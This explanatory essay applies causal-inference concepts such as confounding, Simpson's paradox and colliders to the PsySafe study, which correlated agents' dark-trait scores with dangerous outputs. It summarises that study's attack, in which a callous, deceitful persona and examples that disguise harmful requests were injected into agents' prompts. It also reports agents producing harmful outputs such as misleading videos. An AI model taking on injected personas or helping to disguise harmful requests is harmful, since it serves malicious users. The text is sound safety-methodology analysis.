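# Confounding in correlational safety studies of multi-agent AI systems

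## How agent traits are correlated with dangerous outputs

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language models that work on a task by passing messages to one another. To predict which agents will write something harmful, some safety researchers measure a trait of each agent, label its outputs as safe or dangerous, and compute the correlation between the two over many trials. This correlation can be misleading if there is a confounder, a third factor that affects both measurements. For example, if one system's design raises its agents' trait scores and also makes dangerous outputs more common, trait scores and dangerous outputs will correlate across systems even if neither affects the other.

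In *PsySafe*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the agents in four multi-agent systems a personality questionnaire and had a language model judge the agents' outputs. They found a correlation of 0.41 between a "dark" personality score and dangerous behaviour, and reported that they had controlled for differences between the systems.

### Agents, base models and frameworks

In this literature, an agent is a language model with a role, a set of instructions and a turn to act. The role and instructions are usually in a system prompt, a text that comes before the rest of the model's input. The underlying language model is called the base model. Several agents can share one base model, in which case the software calls the same model with different instructions for each agent. This software, called the framework, determines how many agents there are, what input each one receives and when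 each one acts. Some papers call the framework a system, a scaffold or a harness.

An agent's framework and base model both affect its safety. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks in a digital workspace, covers 20 pairings of a framework with a base model. Unsafe behaviour appeared across the pairings, and even the base model with the best safety record was more or less safe depending on the framework.

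The four frameworks in *PsySafe* differ a good deal in the number and roles of their agents. In Camel, one agent restates the task in more specific terms, then an agent playing the user gives instructions to an agent playing the assistant, which carries them out. AutoGen is a toolkit for conversations among several agents, which here include a planner that may only draw up plans and an assistant that works on them. MetaGPT imitates a software firm, where one agent writes the product goals, another chooses a technical approach and a third lays out the program files. *PsySafe* describes AutoGPT as a single-agent system.

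Such differences can change the output of a run (one task carried out once by one framework under one condition). In one MetaGPT transcript with no attack in place, the agents are asked to develop a program for stealing personal information, and they produce a specification for a secure program that *stores* it. MetaGPT's tendency to turn every request into a respectable product document may have contributed, though we can't be sure from a single transcript.

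### Tasks, attacks and the judge

The study has 200 safe tasks and 659 dangerous ones. A typical safe task is to make videos and infographics for a website. The dangerous tasks fall into 13 categories. The largest is malware, with 91 tasks, and the smallest is legal opinion, with 30. In some categories, such as health consultation and financial advice, the danger is that a model gives advice it should not give, rather than that it helps with a crime.

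Zhang and colleagues ran the frameworks under three conditions. In the first, they did not attack the agents. In the second, the "human input" attack, they inserted hostile text where a person normally addresses the system, so the user-facing agent would read it. In the third, they also inserted the text in each agent's system prompt, next to the description of its ordinary job. The text describes a callous, deceitful and disloyal character, created by inverting six dimensions of human morality from psychological research, and instructs the agent to answer as that character. For the dangerous tasks, it also includes examples that disguise the request's purpose.

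An attack can lead agents to produce harmful outputs even when their task is safe. After an attack, Camel agents given a website task planned videos meant to mislead viewers.

If every framework attempted every task under every condition, the study comprised 859 × 4 × 3 = 10,308 runs, many of them with several agents and several rounds of conversation. In this main comparison, all the agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613, OpenAI's June 2023 version of the model. Holding the base model constant was a good decision because it rules out differences between base models as an explanation for differences between frameworks. A separate experiment compared ten base models.

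GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each output was dangerous. To check its judgments, Zhang and colleagues had a human evaluator rate interactions from the third condition. The two sets of ratings were close, but the human found slightly more danger because the model had rated some hazardous outputs as safe. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because nearly every run in the third condition contained something dangerous. A judge could agree with the human there and still flag safe outputs in ordinary runs. Because the judge and the agents share a base model, they may also fail to recognize the same dangers.

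All of these models date from 2023, so the study's danger rates are very little evidence about agents that run on 2026 models. The study is still a useful case because it reports the correlation, its p-value, a claim to have controlled for the system, and a table of averages that other people can re-analyse. This type of research is also current, as *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses dark personalities to test the safety of language models. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent security, audits 44 evaluations and benchmarks. The open problems it lists include isolating interaction effects and designing comparable metrics.

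### The trait score

The trait in question is the "dark triad", psychologists' name for the combination of Machiavellianism (roughly, manipulativeness), psychopathy and narcissism. In a common short test for it, the Dark Triad Dirty Dozen, people rate how far they agree with twelve statements, four for each of the three parts. One of the psychopathy statements is "I tend to lack remorse".

Researchers had given language models tests like this before. In *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* (2022), GPT-3, its successors and a Llama 2 model mostly scored above the human average on a related questionnaire. In *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023), Huang, Wang and colleagues included the Dirty Dozen, with answers from 1 to 9, among thirteen psychological scales for language models.

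In *PsySafe*, the agent chooses one of three answers to each of 12 statements, worth 1, 5 or 9 points, and the trait score is the sum. Scores range from 12 to 108, and an agent that always chose the middle answer would score 60. Because the answers are four points apart, a single questionnaire can produce only 25 different scores (12, 16, 20 and so on).

Researchers already dispute what such a score measures in people. Kajonius, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *The (mis)measurement of the Dark Triad Dirty Dozen*, gave the test to 3,698 people and compared the answers of 500 of them with longer tests of the same three traits. The correlations were between 0.41 and 0.49, which is moderate for tests meant to measure the same traits. They also concluded that the narcissism items add nothing to the manipulative, antisocial core of the scale. In *PsySafe* those items account for 36 of the 108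 points, so an agent can raise its total by saying it wants admiration and status.

The base model was the same throughout, but the average scores in the four frameworks ranged from about 26 to 37 with no attack and from about 68 to 88 under the third condition. An agent's score must therefore depend heavily on the text given to the model. Under the third condition, that text describes the agent as callous and deceitful, which are traits the questionnaire measures. An agent that follows the instruction to play the part will get a high score for that reason alone.

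The task matters as well. Zhang and colleagues observed that agents tended to get safer trait scores on dangerous tasks than on safe ones. Under the third condition, the Camel agents averaged 68.0 on dangerous tasks and 76.6 on safe ones. They attribute this to openly dangerous requests triggering the model's safety training. That seems plausible, and it means that the "trait" is closer to a passing state of the conversation than to a personality in the everyday sense.

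### The two danger rates

Zhang and colleagues defined two danger rates for conversations among several agents. The process danger rate (PDR) is the share of tasks in which at least one agent gives a dangerous output. The joint danger rate (JDR) is the share of tasks in which every agent gives a dangerous output in a given round.

To write this as a formula, let d(p, i, t) equal 1 if the judge finds the output of agent i on task p in round t dangerous, and 0 if the judge finds it safe. Let |P| be the number of tasks. Then:

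PDR(t) = (1 / |P|) × Σₚ maxᵢ d(p, i, t)

JDR(t) = (1 / |P|) × Σₚ minᵢ d(p, i, t)

The maximum over the agents is 1 if at least one agent gives a dangerous output, while the minimum is 1 only if all of them do. For example, two agents might both give dangerous outputs on one of four tasks, only one of them on each of two others, and neither on the last. The process rate would then be 3/4 and the joint rate 1/4.

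The process and joint rates can differ greatly in practice. When Camel received the human-input attack on safe tasks, its process rate was 94.9%, while its joint rate stayed below 3% in every round. At least one agent produced a dangerous output in nearly every conversation, but the agents almost never all did so in the same round.

The published figures do not quite match the formulas. The formula for the process rate applies to one round, but each condition has a single published process rate, with no round specified, alongside joint rates for up to three rounds. Presumably the process rate covers the whole run. The AutoGPT results also suggest this. With one agent and one round, the two rates would have to be equal, but under the human-input attack on safe tasks AutoGPT has a process rate of 94.4% and a joint rate of 60.2%. Either the process rate covers more than one round, or AutoGPT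 ran with more than one agent in these tests.

### From scores and labels to a correlation

A correlation coefficient is a number from −1 to +1 that measures the strength and direction of the linear relationship between two quantities. It is positive when one quantity tends to be higher as the other increases, negative when one tends to be lower as the other increases, and zero when there is no linear trend.

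Here one quantity is a score and the other is a label with only two values, dangerous (1) or safe (0). The ordinary coefficient, Pearson's r, works for this too. In this special case it goes by the name of the point-biserial correlation, and the formula becomes simpler:

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(n₁n₀ / n²)

In the formula, M₁ is the mean trait score for dangerous outputs, M₀ is the mean for safe outputs, and s is the standard deviation of all the scores. Of the n observations, n₁ are dangerous and n₀ are safe. The formula divides the difference between the means by s, then multiplies the result by a factor that depends on how evenly the observations are split between dangerous and safe.

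In a hypothetical set of ten outputs, the six safe ones come from agents with trait scores of 24, 28, 28, 32, 32 and 60, which average 34. The four dangerous ones come from agents with scores of 28, 32, 52 and 72, which average 46. The standard deviation of all ten scores is 15.6, so the gap of 12 points is 0.77 standard deviations. Multiplying this by the second factor, √(24/100) = 0.49, gives an r of about 0.38.

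That is a little below the correlation in *PsySafe*, and it shows what a correlation of this size looks like. Agents with higher scores tended to produce more dangerous outputs, but two of the four dangerous outputs came from agents with ordinary scores, and one of the three highest scorers produced none.

Zhang and colleagues found a pooled correlation of 0.41, calculated over the data from all four frameworks together, with a p-value printed as "0.0". A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if there were really none. It would not be exactly zero here, so it must have been rounded. Squaring the coefficient gives 0.17, so a straight-line relation with the label accounts for about 17% of the variance in the trait scores.

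It is hard to conclude much more because the paper does not report the number of observations, the two means, the standard deviation or the split between safe and dangerous outputs. It also does not specify whether an observation is a run, an agent or a single output, or which attack conditions were pooled. Without the split, a correlation of 0.41 does not show how far apart the mean scores for dangerous and safe outputs were. They were 0.82 standard deviations apart if half of the outputs were dangerous, but 1.37 if only one in ten was.

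The missing number cannot be worked out from the design either. With exactly 200 safe tasks, every danger rate on those tasks would be a multiple of half a percentage point, but several are not (Camel's 5.6% without an attack, for example). Either some runs dropped out or the count was different from the start. The abstract of the *PsySafe* conference paper describes the data and code as public. According to the front page of the *PsySafe* code repository, however, the code is still being organised, and there is no run-level data there.

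### Four plots and a claim of control

Zhang and colleagues also give no coefficient for any single framework. Instead, they provide a figure with four plots, one per framework, each showing the distribution of trait scores for safe and dangerous outputs. They write that they drew the plots separately, "thereby controlling for system-specific variables".

The paper's description of the plots is rather mixed. In AutoGPT the two distributions are clearly separate, with safe outputs at the low end of the scale and a sharp peak of dangerous ones at the high end. In AutoGen safe outputs peak around the middle, while dangerous ones spread more widely, with a notable peak higher up. Camel's distributions overlap, and the paper calls the correlation there less pronounced. In MetaGPT both distributions peak in the middle and overlap heavily, though dangerous outputs have a second, smaller peak at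 high scores. The paper concludes that the tendency exists in all four systems but varies in strength.

The separate plots are sensible because they let a reader compare observations within each framework. But the claim of control can apply only to the plots, because the 0.41 was calculated from the merged data, and the formula above ignores which framework each observation came from. Even the plots do not hold the attack condition or the kind of task constant if they include runs from all conditions. They very probably do, because average scores near the top of the scale occur only under attack.

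### Cause and warning

Zhang and colleagues conclude that dark traits cause agents to behave dangerously, and also that a high trait score indicates an agent is likely to behave dangerously, whatever the reason. They do not always distinguish the causal claim from the predictive one.

The causal conclusion rests on experiments that changed the agents' instructions, as well as on the 0.41 correlation. In one experiment, removing the description of the dark character from the attack text while leaving the rest in place lowered the process danger rate on safe tasks from 100% to 3.3% and the average trait score from 85 to 34. This is good evidence that the description causes dangerous outputs, but much weaker evidence that it does so through a dark *trait* as the questionnaire measures it. The same text could raise the score and produce the dangerous output separately, just as an actor's script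 determines both what the character says about himself and what he does. The paper's limitations section acknowledges that it is not yet known how the injected traits affect the agent.

A trait score could help predict dangerous behaviour even if the trait doesn't cause it, just as a falling barometer warns of storms without causing them. Zhang and colleagues relied on this when they built a defence that tests agents before they act and rewrites the instructions of those with high scores. But the score sometimes failed to signal danger. When AutoGen received the human-input attack on dangerous tasks, its process danger rate rose from 31.2% to 76.9%, while its average trait score rose only from 31.1 to 32.1. In the comparison of base models on dangerous tasks, the agents with the higher average score had the lower process danger rate. Agents on GPT-4 Turbo averaged a trait score of 99.6 with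 a danger rate of 30.8%, while agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 83.3 with a rate of 98.4%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agents with safe scores can behave dangerously, and they call the psychological testing of agents immature.

A company that runs only AutoGen needs a warning score that separates AutoGen's dangerous runs from its safe ones. If much of the pooled correlation of 0.41 came from differences between AutoGen and the other three frameworks, the score would be of little help to that company.

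## Confounding by framework

A pooled correlation compares runs from different frameworks, so the framework can be a confounder. The framework can produce a correlation even if high-scoring and low-scoring agents behave alike within every framework.

### A common cause

Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, introduce confounding with an example in which one pedestrian looks up at the sky and so does another. The second may have copied the first, but if there was a thunderous noise overhead, both may have reacted to it. Hernán and Robins define confounding as the bias that arises when a supposed cause and its supposed effect have a common cause.

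For agents, the supposed cause is the trait and the supposed effect is a dangerous output. A causal diagram draws such relationships as arrows, where each arrow stands for a direct effect. The framework affects the trait score, for instance because its role descriptions change how an agent answers the questionnaire. It also affects the danger separately, for instance because it includes or lacks an agent that reviews the others' work. The score and the danger may therefore be connected in two ways:

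trait score → dangerous output

trait score ← framework → dangerous output

The path through the framework is called a backdoor path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause. It produces a correlation without an effect, since changing an agent's trait would not change the framework. A pooled correlation mixes the contributions of the two paths, and collecting more runs doesn't remove the confounding, because the backdoor path stays open at any sample size.

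(A questionnaire score is only a measurement and can't make an agent do anything. The arrow from the score to the output is shorthand for an effect of the disposition that the score is supposed to measure.)

Defining a confounder as a "common cause" is good enough for most purposes, but an exact definition is hard to give. The traditional definition was a variable that precedes the supposed cause and is associated with both the cause and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, explain that this is inadequate because controlling for such a variable sometimes introduces bias. Suppose a review team flags a set-up before it runs if the role descriptions are hostile or the agents have internet access, and that hostile roles raise only the trait score while internet access raises only the danger. The flag is then associated with both the trait score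 and the danger, though it causes neither. Flagged set-ups without hostile roles must have internet access, so an analyst who looked only at flagged set-ups would find that low scorers are more dangerous, even if there is no association across all set-ups.

VanderWeele and Shpitser's own definition starts from what would have happened in the same run with a different trait. Let T be the trait score and D the outcome (1 if dangerous, 0 if safe), and let Dₜ be the outcome that the run would have had if the trait had been at level t. There is no confounding, given a set of variables S, if

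Dₜ ⊥ T | S

This means that among runs with the same values of S, Dₜ is statistically independent of T. At any given level of the trait, the agents in these runs that actually scored high would have behaved just like those that actually scored low. A confounder is then a variable, set before the trait, that belongs to some minimal set of variables that removes the confounding. A set is minimal if no variables can be dropped from it without bringing the confounding back. Of the six definitions that VanderWeele and Shpitser compared, only this one guarantees both that controlling for all the confounders removes the confounding and that each confounder is worth controlling for in some context.

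Under this definition, the framework can be one of several confounders. In *PsySafe*, the attack text raised both trait scores and danger rates, so plotting each framework separately closes the backdoor path through the framework but leaves open the one through the attack condition.

### Two frameworks with no association in either

Suppose that researchers run two hypothetical frameworks 1,000 times each, and sort the runs by whether the agent's trait score was low or high.

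| | Low-score runs | Of these, dangerous | High-score runs | Of these, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework A | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Framework B | 100 | 50 (50%) | 900 | 450 (50%) |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 1,000 | 460 (46%) |

A tenth of the runs in framework A and half of those in framework B are dangerous, whatever their trait score. Someone who already knows which framework produced a run therefore can't use its trait score to better predict whether it is dangerous.

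In the pooled row, however, high-score runs are more than three times as likely to be dangerous. The odds of danger are 460 to 540 for high scores and 140 to 860 for low ones, an odds ratio of about 5.2. This is because nine-tenths of the low-score runs come from A, the safer framework, and nine-tenths of the high-score runs come from B, the more dangerous one. Comparing high with low scores therefore mostly compares B with A.

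If we code the scores as 0 and 1, the pooled correlation is 0.35, a little below the 0.41 in *PsySafe*. Raising framework B's danger rate from 50% to 59% would bring the pooled correlation to 0.41. A correlation of that size is therefore possible with no association inside any framework, though this doesn't show that the correlation in *PsySafe* arose this way.

### Splitting the pooled covariance

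A simple identity shows how much of a pooled correlation comes from differences between frameworks. It is easiest to state for the covariance, which is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. (Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation.) With F for the framework, and E for an average,

Cov(T, D) = E[Cov(T, D | F)] + Cov(E[T | F], E[D | F])

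The pooled covariance is the average covariance within frameworks plus the covariance of the framework means. Both terms weight each framework by its share of the runs.

This follows from splitting each run's deviation from the overall mean into the run's distance from its framework's mean and that mean's distance from the overall mean. Multiplying the trait score's deviation by the danger's deviation, with both split this way, gives four terms. The product of the two within-framework distances averages to the within-framework part, and the product of the two between-framework distances averages to the between-framework part. The other two terms each multiply a within-framework distance by a between-framework one. They average to zero because the distances from a framework's mean cancel out within that framework.

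When there are only two frameworks, with shares w and 1 − w of the runs, the between-framework part becomes

w(1 − w) × (difference in mean trait score) × (difference in danger rate)

In the example, each framework's share is one half, the mean scores are 0.1 and 0.9, and the danger rates are 0.1 and 0.5. The between-framework part is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.08. The within-framework part is zero, so the pooled covariance is also 0.08. The standard deviations are 0.5 for the score and 0.458 for the danger, so the correlation is 0.08 / (0.5 × 0.458) = 0.35. With four frameworks, as in *PsySafe*, the between-framework part is the sum of such products over the six pairs of frameworks, with each pair's shares in place of w and 1 − w.

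The between-framework part is the product of the two differences, so it would be zero if frameworks A and B had the same danger rate or the same average score. People sometimes forget this and blame a third variable too quickly. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, asked language models whether Dutch data on research grants showed a bias in favour of men. All the models they tested answered wrongly, either by taking the raw percentages as evidence of bias or by appealing to Simpson's paradox with academic discipline as the hidden variable. Women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines, so discipline could not be the hidden variable.

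The identity also works for correlations, in a slightly longer form. Let b(T) be the share of the variance in trait scores that lies between frameworks, and b(D) the same share for danger. Then

pooled r = within r × √[(1 − b(T))(1 − b(D))] + between r × √[b(T) × b(D)]

where "within r" is the average within-framework covariance divided by the square roots of the average within-framework variances. In the example, 64% of the variance in scores and 19% of the variance in danger lie between the frameworks. The between-framework correlation is 1, because a straight line always fits two points. The result is √(0.64 × 0.19), or 0.35 again. So the frameworks can contribute a good deal to a pooled correlation even when most of the variation in danger is among runs of the same framework.

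Zhang and colleagues did not publish the within-framework covariances, so nobody can split their 0.41 this way from the paper alone. Splitting it by attack condition in place of F would also be worthwhile, because the strongest attack changed the average trait scores by much more than the frameworks differed from one another within a condition.

### Simpson's paradox

Many people would call the table above a case of Simpson's paradox. In the strict sense it isn't one. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, defines the phenomenon as a reversal: the association has one sign in the data as a whole and the opposite sign in *every* subgroup. In the table, the association only disappears. (Pearl notes that Simpson's own paper of 1951, and the earlier work on the subject by Karl Pearson and Udny Yule, also described associations that vanish rather than reverse.)

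A full reversal needs only a small change to the danger rates:

| | Low-score runs | Of these, dangerous | High-score runs | Of these, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework A | 900 | 108 (12%) | 100 | 8 (8%) |
| Framework B | 100 | 60 (60%) | 900 | 450 (50%) |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 168 (16.8%) | 1,000 | 458 (45.8%) |

High-scoring agents are now safer within both frameworks, but they still look far more dangerous in the pooled data. The within-framework component of the covariance is −0.006 and the between-framework component is +0.079, so the differences between the frameworks' means easily outweigh the relationship within each framework.

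Pearl proved that an action that makes an event more (or less) likely in every subgroup must also make it more (or less) likely overall, provided that the action doesn't change the sizes of the subgroups. If the framework is the only confounder, raising the trait from a low to a high score in every run, and changing nothing else, would reduce the danger from 12% to 8% in framework A and from 60% to 50% in framework B. The overall danger would fall from 36% to 29%. The pooled rates, 16.8% for low scores and 45.8% for high scores, wrongly suggest that raising the trait increases the danger.

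The best-known real-life example is admission to the University of California at Berkeley in 1973, which Gaudet and Dessimoz (2016) use in *Gene Ontology* to warn biologists about pooled data. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, and was sued for bias. But individual departments admitted men and women at similar rates, and most slightly favoured women. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected more of their applicants. The case does not quite meet Pearl's definition, because the reversal occurred in most departments but not all.

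Confounding can reverse an association in every subgroup, but a study can be confounded without such a reversal. Confounding can also shrink an association, exaggerate it or create one where none exists, and these effects are more likely in practice than a full reversal.

### Group averages and differing effects

An ecological correlation is a correlation between group averages rather than between individuals. The sociologist William Robinson made the term famous in "Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals" (1950). In the 1930 US census, he found a correlation of about 0.12 between being foreign-born and being illiterate among individuals. Between the percentages for whole states, the correlation was about −0.53. Immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate, but they tended to live in states where literacy was high.

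For agents, the ecological correlation is the between-framework correlation. In the two-framework example it is 1, while the pooled correlation is 0.35 and the within-framework correlation is zero. The 0.41 in *PsySafe* is a pooled correlation, but correlating the average scores and danger rates in the study's results table gives an ecological one. That ecological correlation does not show that higher-scoring agents within AutoGen are more dangerous.

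The trait may also really affect behaviour, but more in one framework than in another. Epidemiologists call this effect modification. It isn't a bias, and it can occur in a randomized experiment. *Causal Inference* gives the example of a heart transplant trial in which the benefit depends on the quality of care in each hospital. Quality of care isn't a confounder there, because transplants are assigned at random. Suppose that raising the trait increases danger from 40% to 60% in one framework and leaves it at 10% in another, and that runs are split equally between the frameworks and, within each, between high and low scores. In the pooled data, danger would rise from 25% to 35%. That is the correct average effect for this mix of runs, but it isn't the effect in either framework.

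A recent study of language models shows how easy it is to confuse this with Simpson's paradox. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models to be less biased about gender, then tested them on multiple-choice questions about other attributes too. Half of the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that one can't tell, and the other half contain enough information for a definite answer. On questions about physical appearance, the accuracy of one model, Mistral 7B, rose by 6.5 percentage points overall, but it fell by 11.0 points on the ambiguous questions and rose by 25.1 on the others.

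Paraschou and colleagues link their findings to Simpson's paradox, but a full reversal would require accuracy to fall on both kinds of question while rising overall. After the training, accuracy rose overall and fell on only one kind. Confounding can't explain much of this, because the model got the same questions before and after the training. The overall change is close to the average of the gain on one kind of question and the loss on the other. The result is still a useful warning, because a reader who saw only the overall gain would have missed a substantial loss.

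A change in the odds ratio after separating the frameworks is not sufficient evidence that the framework was a confounder. Hernán, Clayton and Keiding (2011), in *The Simpson's paradox unraveled*, point out that earlier explanations had attributed the paradox to two separate things, confounding and "non-collapsibility", which means that a measure can differ between the pooled data and the subgroups without any confounding. Suppose that two frameworks each have equal numbers of high-score and low-score runs. Danger rises with the score from 10% to 50% in one framework and from 50% to 90% in the other, so the odds ratio is 9 in both. In the pooled data danger rises from 30% to 70%, and the odds ratio is only 5.4. A difference in danger rates doesn't have this problem. In this example it is 40 percentage points in both frameworks and in the pooled data.

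### Mediators and colliders

Separating the runs by every variable in the log files would be a mistake, because separating them by some of those variables produces misleading results.

A mediator is a step on the way from the cause to the effect. Suppose that agents with darker traits are less likely to go back and correct a harmful draft, and that uncorrected drafts are more often dangerous:

trait → self-correction → dangerous output

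We can reuse the numbers in the first table for this. Suppose all 2,000 runs come from a single framework, and the researchers assigned the trait at random. Row A now contains the runs in which the agent corrected its draft, and row B contains the rest. Low-trait agents corrected their drafts in 900 of 1,000 runs, and high-trait agents in 100 of 1,000. Of the runs with a correction, 10% were dangerous, compared with 50% of the runs without one.

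In this example, the trait raises the danger from 14% to 46%, entirely by making agents less likely to correct themselves. An analyst who controls for self-correction will compare 10% with 10% among agents that correct themselves and 50% with 50% among those that don't, and conclude that the trait is harmless. Controlling for refusals would lead to the same error if a darker trait makes an agent less willing to refuse a dangerous task.

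Since the numbers are identical, no statistical test of the table can determine whether to separate the rows. That requires knowing what A and B are. Pearl credits Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick with showing this in 1981, though they did not put it in causal terms. Under his rule, a single third variable should be held constant if the supposed cause does not affect it and if doing so blocks every backdoor path. The framework, unlike self-correction and refusal, meets the first condition, because researchers choose it before the agent answers any questionnaire. Whether holding the framework constant also blocks every backdoor path depends on what else differs between runs, such as the attack.

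The department in the Berkeley case is more naturally seen as a mediator than as a confounder, which is what Gaudet and Dessimoz call it. Sex influenced the choice of department, which influenced the chance of admission, but the choice of department can't affect an applicant's sex. Looking within departments is then a reasonable way to test whether each department treated men and women alike, but not whether women had a worse chance for any reason, including the reasons why they applied where they did. Similarly, a safety researcher may legitimately ask whether a trait has some effect besides making self-correction rarer, but that is a different question from whether the trait makes agents dangerous.

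A collider is a common *effect* of two variables, so the arrows meet at it:

trait → completed run ← dangerous output

Holding a collider constant can create an association between two things that have none. In Pearl's example, two coins fall independently, but if we learn that at least one is tails, finding that one is heads means the other is tails.

In agent studies, the obvious collider is whether a run finished. Suppose a study has 1,000 low-trait and 1,000 high-trait runs, 30% of the runs in each group are dangerous, and the number of turns is limited. High-trait agents use up turns by arguing, and dangerous outputs use up turns because a filter sends them back. Suppose also that 95% of runs with neither delay finish, compared with 90% of those with one and 30% of those with both. The finished low-trait runs will then include 665 safe and 270 dangerous ones, so 28.9% of them are dangerous.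 The finished high-trait runs will include 630 safe and 90 dangerous ones, or 12.5%. If the researchers drop the unfinished runs, which may seem like ordinary data cleaning, high-trait agents will look less than half as dangerous as low-trait ones.

This bias comes from selecting runs, whereas confounding is present before any selection. The bias is hard for readers to detect because the runs that would reveal it are missing. The odd danger rates in *PsySafe* suggest that some of its runs may have dropped out, which could bias its results if the trait and the danger affected which ones did.

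Missing answers also affected the results for Mistral 7B. Before training, the model gave no valid answer to 105 of the 1,576 questions about physical appearance, compared with only one after training. The published accuracies match the published counts only if one excludes the invalid answers. Counting them as wrong raises the overall gain from 6.5 to 11.0 points and reduces the loss on ambiguous questions from 11.0 to 7.6 points. Neither method is obviously right, but training changed which answers were valid, and the questions without valid answers before training may well have been ones the model would have got wrong.

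### Using a confounded score as a warning

A developer might reply with the case of the barometer: a score can be a useful warning without being a cause.

Hernán and Robins argue that confounded associations are real and lack only a causal interpretation, objecting to Yule's description of them as "fictitious" and "illusory". For a run picked at random from the first table, someone who knows its score but not its framework would be correct to forecast a 46% chance of danger if the score is high and a 14% chance if it is low.

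But anyone operating the agents knows which framework they use, so the score adds nothing for them. The forecasts also depend on the mix of frameworks. The next table changes only the shares of runs from frameworks A and B, except in the last row, which replaces B with a framework C. C's agents score as high as B's but give a dangerous output in only 2% of runs.

| Mix of runs | Danger if the score is low | Danger if the score is high |
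|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 14% | 46% |
| Nine-tenths A, one-tenth B | 10.5% | 30% |
| Only A | 10% | 10% |
| Half A, half C | 9.2% | 2.8% |

The warning is useless when all the runs use framework A, and worse than useless when they use A and C, because it then directs attention to the safer runs. The trait itself has no effect in any of the frameworks.

The mix of attack conditions matters in the same way. If Zhang and colleagues ran each of their three conditions equally often, the share of runs under attack, w, was two-thirds, whereas in ordinary use it might be one in a hundred. The factor w(1 − w) in the between-group covariance would then be 0.22 in the study and 0.0099 in ordinary use, about 22 times smaller. The correlation would shrink by less, since the variances would shrink too, but a score that mainly distinguishes attacked from unattacked runs would have far less to distinguish.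 An operator might still want such a score to detect attacks, in which case the right test would be how well it detects them compared with simply searching the input for hostile text.

Causal relationships don't always carry over to new settings, because average effects also depend on the makeup of the population when there is effect modification. *Causal Inference* gives the example of two populations in which 1% and 10% of people are allergic to anaesthesia. Heart transplants will cause more deaths in the second population, even though each allergic person reacts in the same way. An association that holds *within* frameworks has the more modest advantage that it doesn't vanish merely because a company uses framework A more and framework B less.

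The reply is weakest when someone acts on the score. If the trait has no effect, training an agent to answer the questionnaire more pleasantly will lower its score but leave its behaviour just as dangerous. The defence in *PsySafe* rewrites the agent's instructions, which could make the agent safer even if the trait has no effect, so the defence's success would not be good evidence that the trait was the cause.

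## Framework design, task mix and sample size as sources of association

A framework can have a high danger rate because it produces more outputs than other frameworks, even if each output is no more likely to be dangerous. Researchers decide which tasks each framework gets and how much weight its data have in the pool. The number of outputs, the choice of tasks and the weighting can each create a correlation between trait scores and danger or change its size.

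### Numbers of agents and rounds

Suppose that each action (one agent's output in one round) has a probability p of being dangerous, whatever the other agents do. The probability that all n actions in a run are safe is then (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one is dangerous is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10%, the probability that at least one action is dangerous is 19% for two actions, 27% for three and 47% for six. The probability that *all* the actions are dangerous is pⁿ, which falls from 1% for two actions to 0.1% for three and one in a million for six.

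In *PsySafe*, Zhang and colleagues ran Camel and AutoGen for three rounds of conversation, but MetaGPT and AutoGPT for only one. The number of agents that the judge rated also varied. They evaluated three of MetaGPT's five agents and two agents from AutoGPT, one that sets goals and one that plans and acts. Having two agents explains how AutoGPT's process and joint danger rates could differ within a single round.

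| Framework | Judged agents | Rounds | Actions per run | Process danger rate if p = 10% | Joint danger rate per round if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 2 | 3 | 6 | 47% | 1% |
| AutoGen | 2 | 3 | 6 | 47% | 1% |
| MetaGPT | 3 | 1 | 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| AutoGPT | 2 | 1 | 2 | 19% | 1% |

(The count for Camel leaves out the agent that restates the task, which would add a seventh action.)

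The process danger rates for dangerous tasks without an attack roughly follow the order the table predicts, at 3.6% for AutoGPT, 14.7% for MetaGPT, 16.0% for Camel and 31.2% for AutoGen. Solving the formula for p gives 1.8%, 5.2%, 2.9% and 6.0% per action, which reduces the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest from about nine to about three. The number of actions may account for a good part of the difference between the frameworks. It can't explain the results under attack, where AutoGPT had process danger rates of at least 94% despite having the fewest actions.

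The number of actions matters most when the risk per action, p, is moderate. The gap in overall risk between six actions and two is 4 percentage points if p is 1%, 38 points if p is 24%, and 1 point if p is 90%.

The number of actions can produce a correlation with the trait if frameworks with more actions also tend to have higher or lower trait scores. Suppose framework A has two agents and an average trait score of 30, while framework B has six agents and an average of 40. Each agent acts once, scores have a standard deviation of 5 within each framework, and the researchers run both frameworks equally often. Every action has a 10% chance of being dangerous, whatever the score.

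The same agent behavior gives a pooled correlation of 0.21 if the researchers call a run dangerous when at least one output is, −0.05 if they call it dangerous only when all the outputs are, and zero if they treat each action as a separate observation.

### Agents that influence one another

The formula assumes that the actions are independent, which is unrealistic. In *PsySafe*'s main comparison, all the agents ran on the same base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even different models tend to make the same errors, more so if they share a developer or a base architecture. Agents on different base models also typically share a prompt template, a source of evidence and some training data, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out.

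*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) includes a simple model of shared errors. With probability ρ, all the agents get the same result, and otherwise they act independently. The model describes correct and incorrect answers, but we can also apply it to dangerous actions. If ρ is 0.5 and each action has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous action is 14.5% for two actions and 28.4% for six, compared with 19% and 47% if the actions were independent. The chance that all six are dangerous is 5%, compared with one in a million under independence. This dependence weakens the effect of adding agents and brings the process and joint danger rates closer together.

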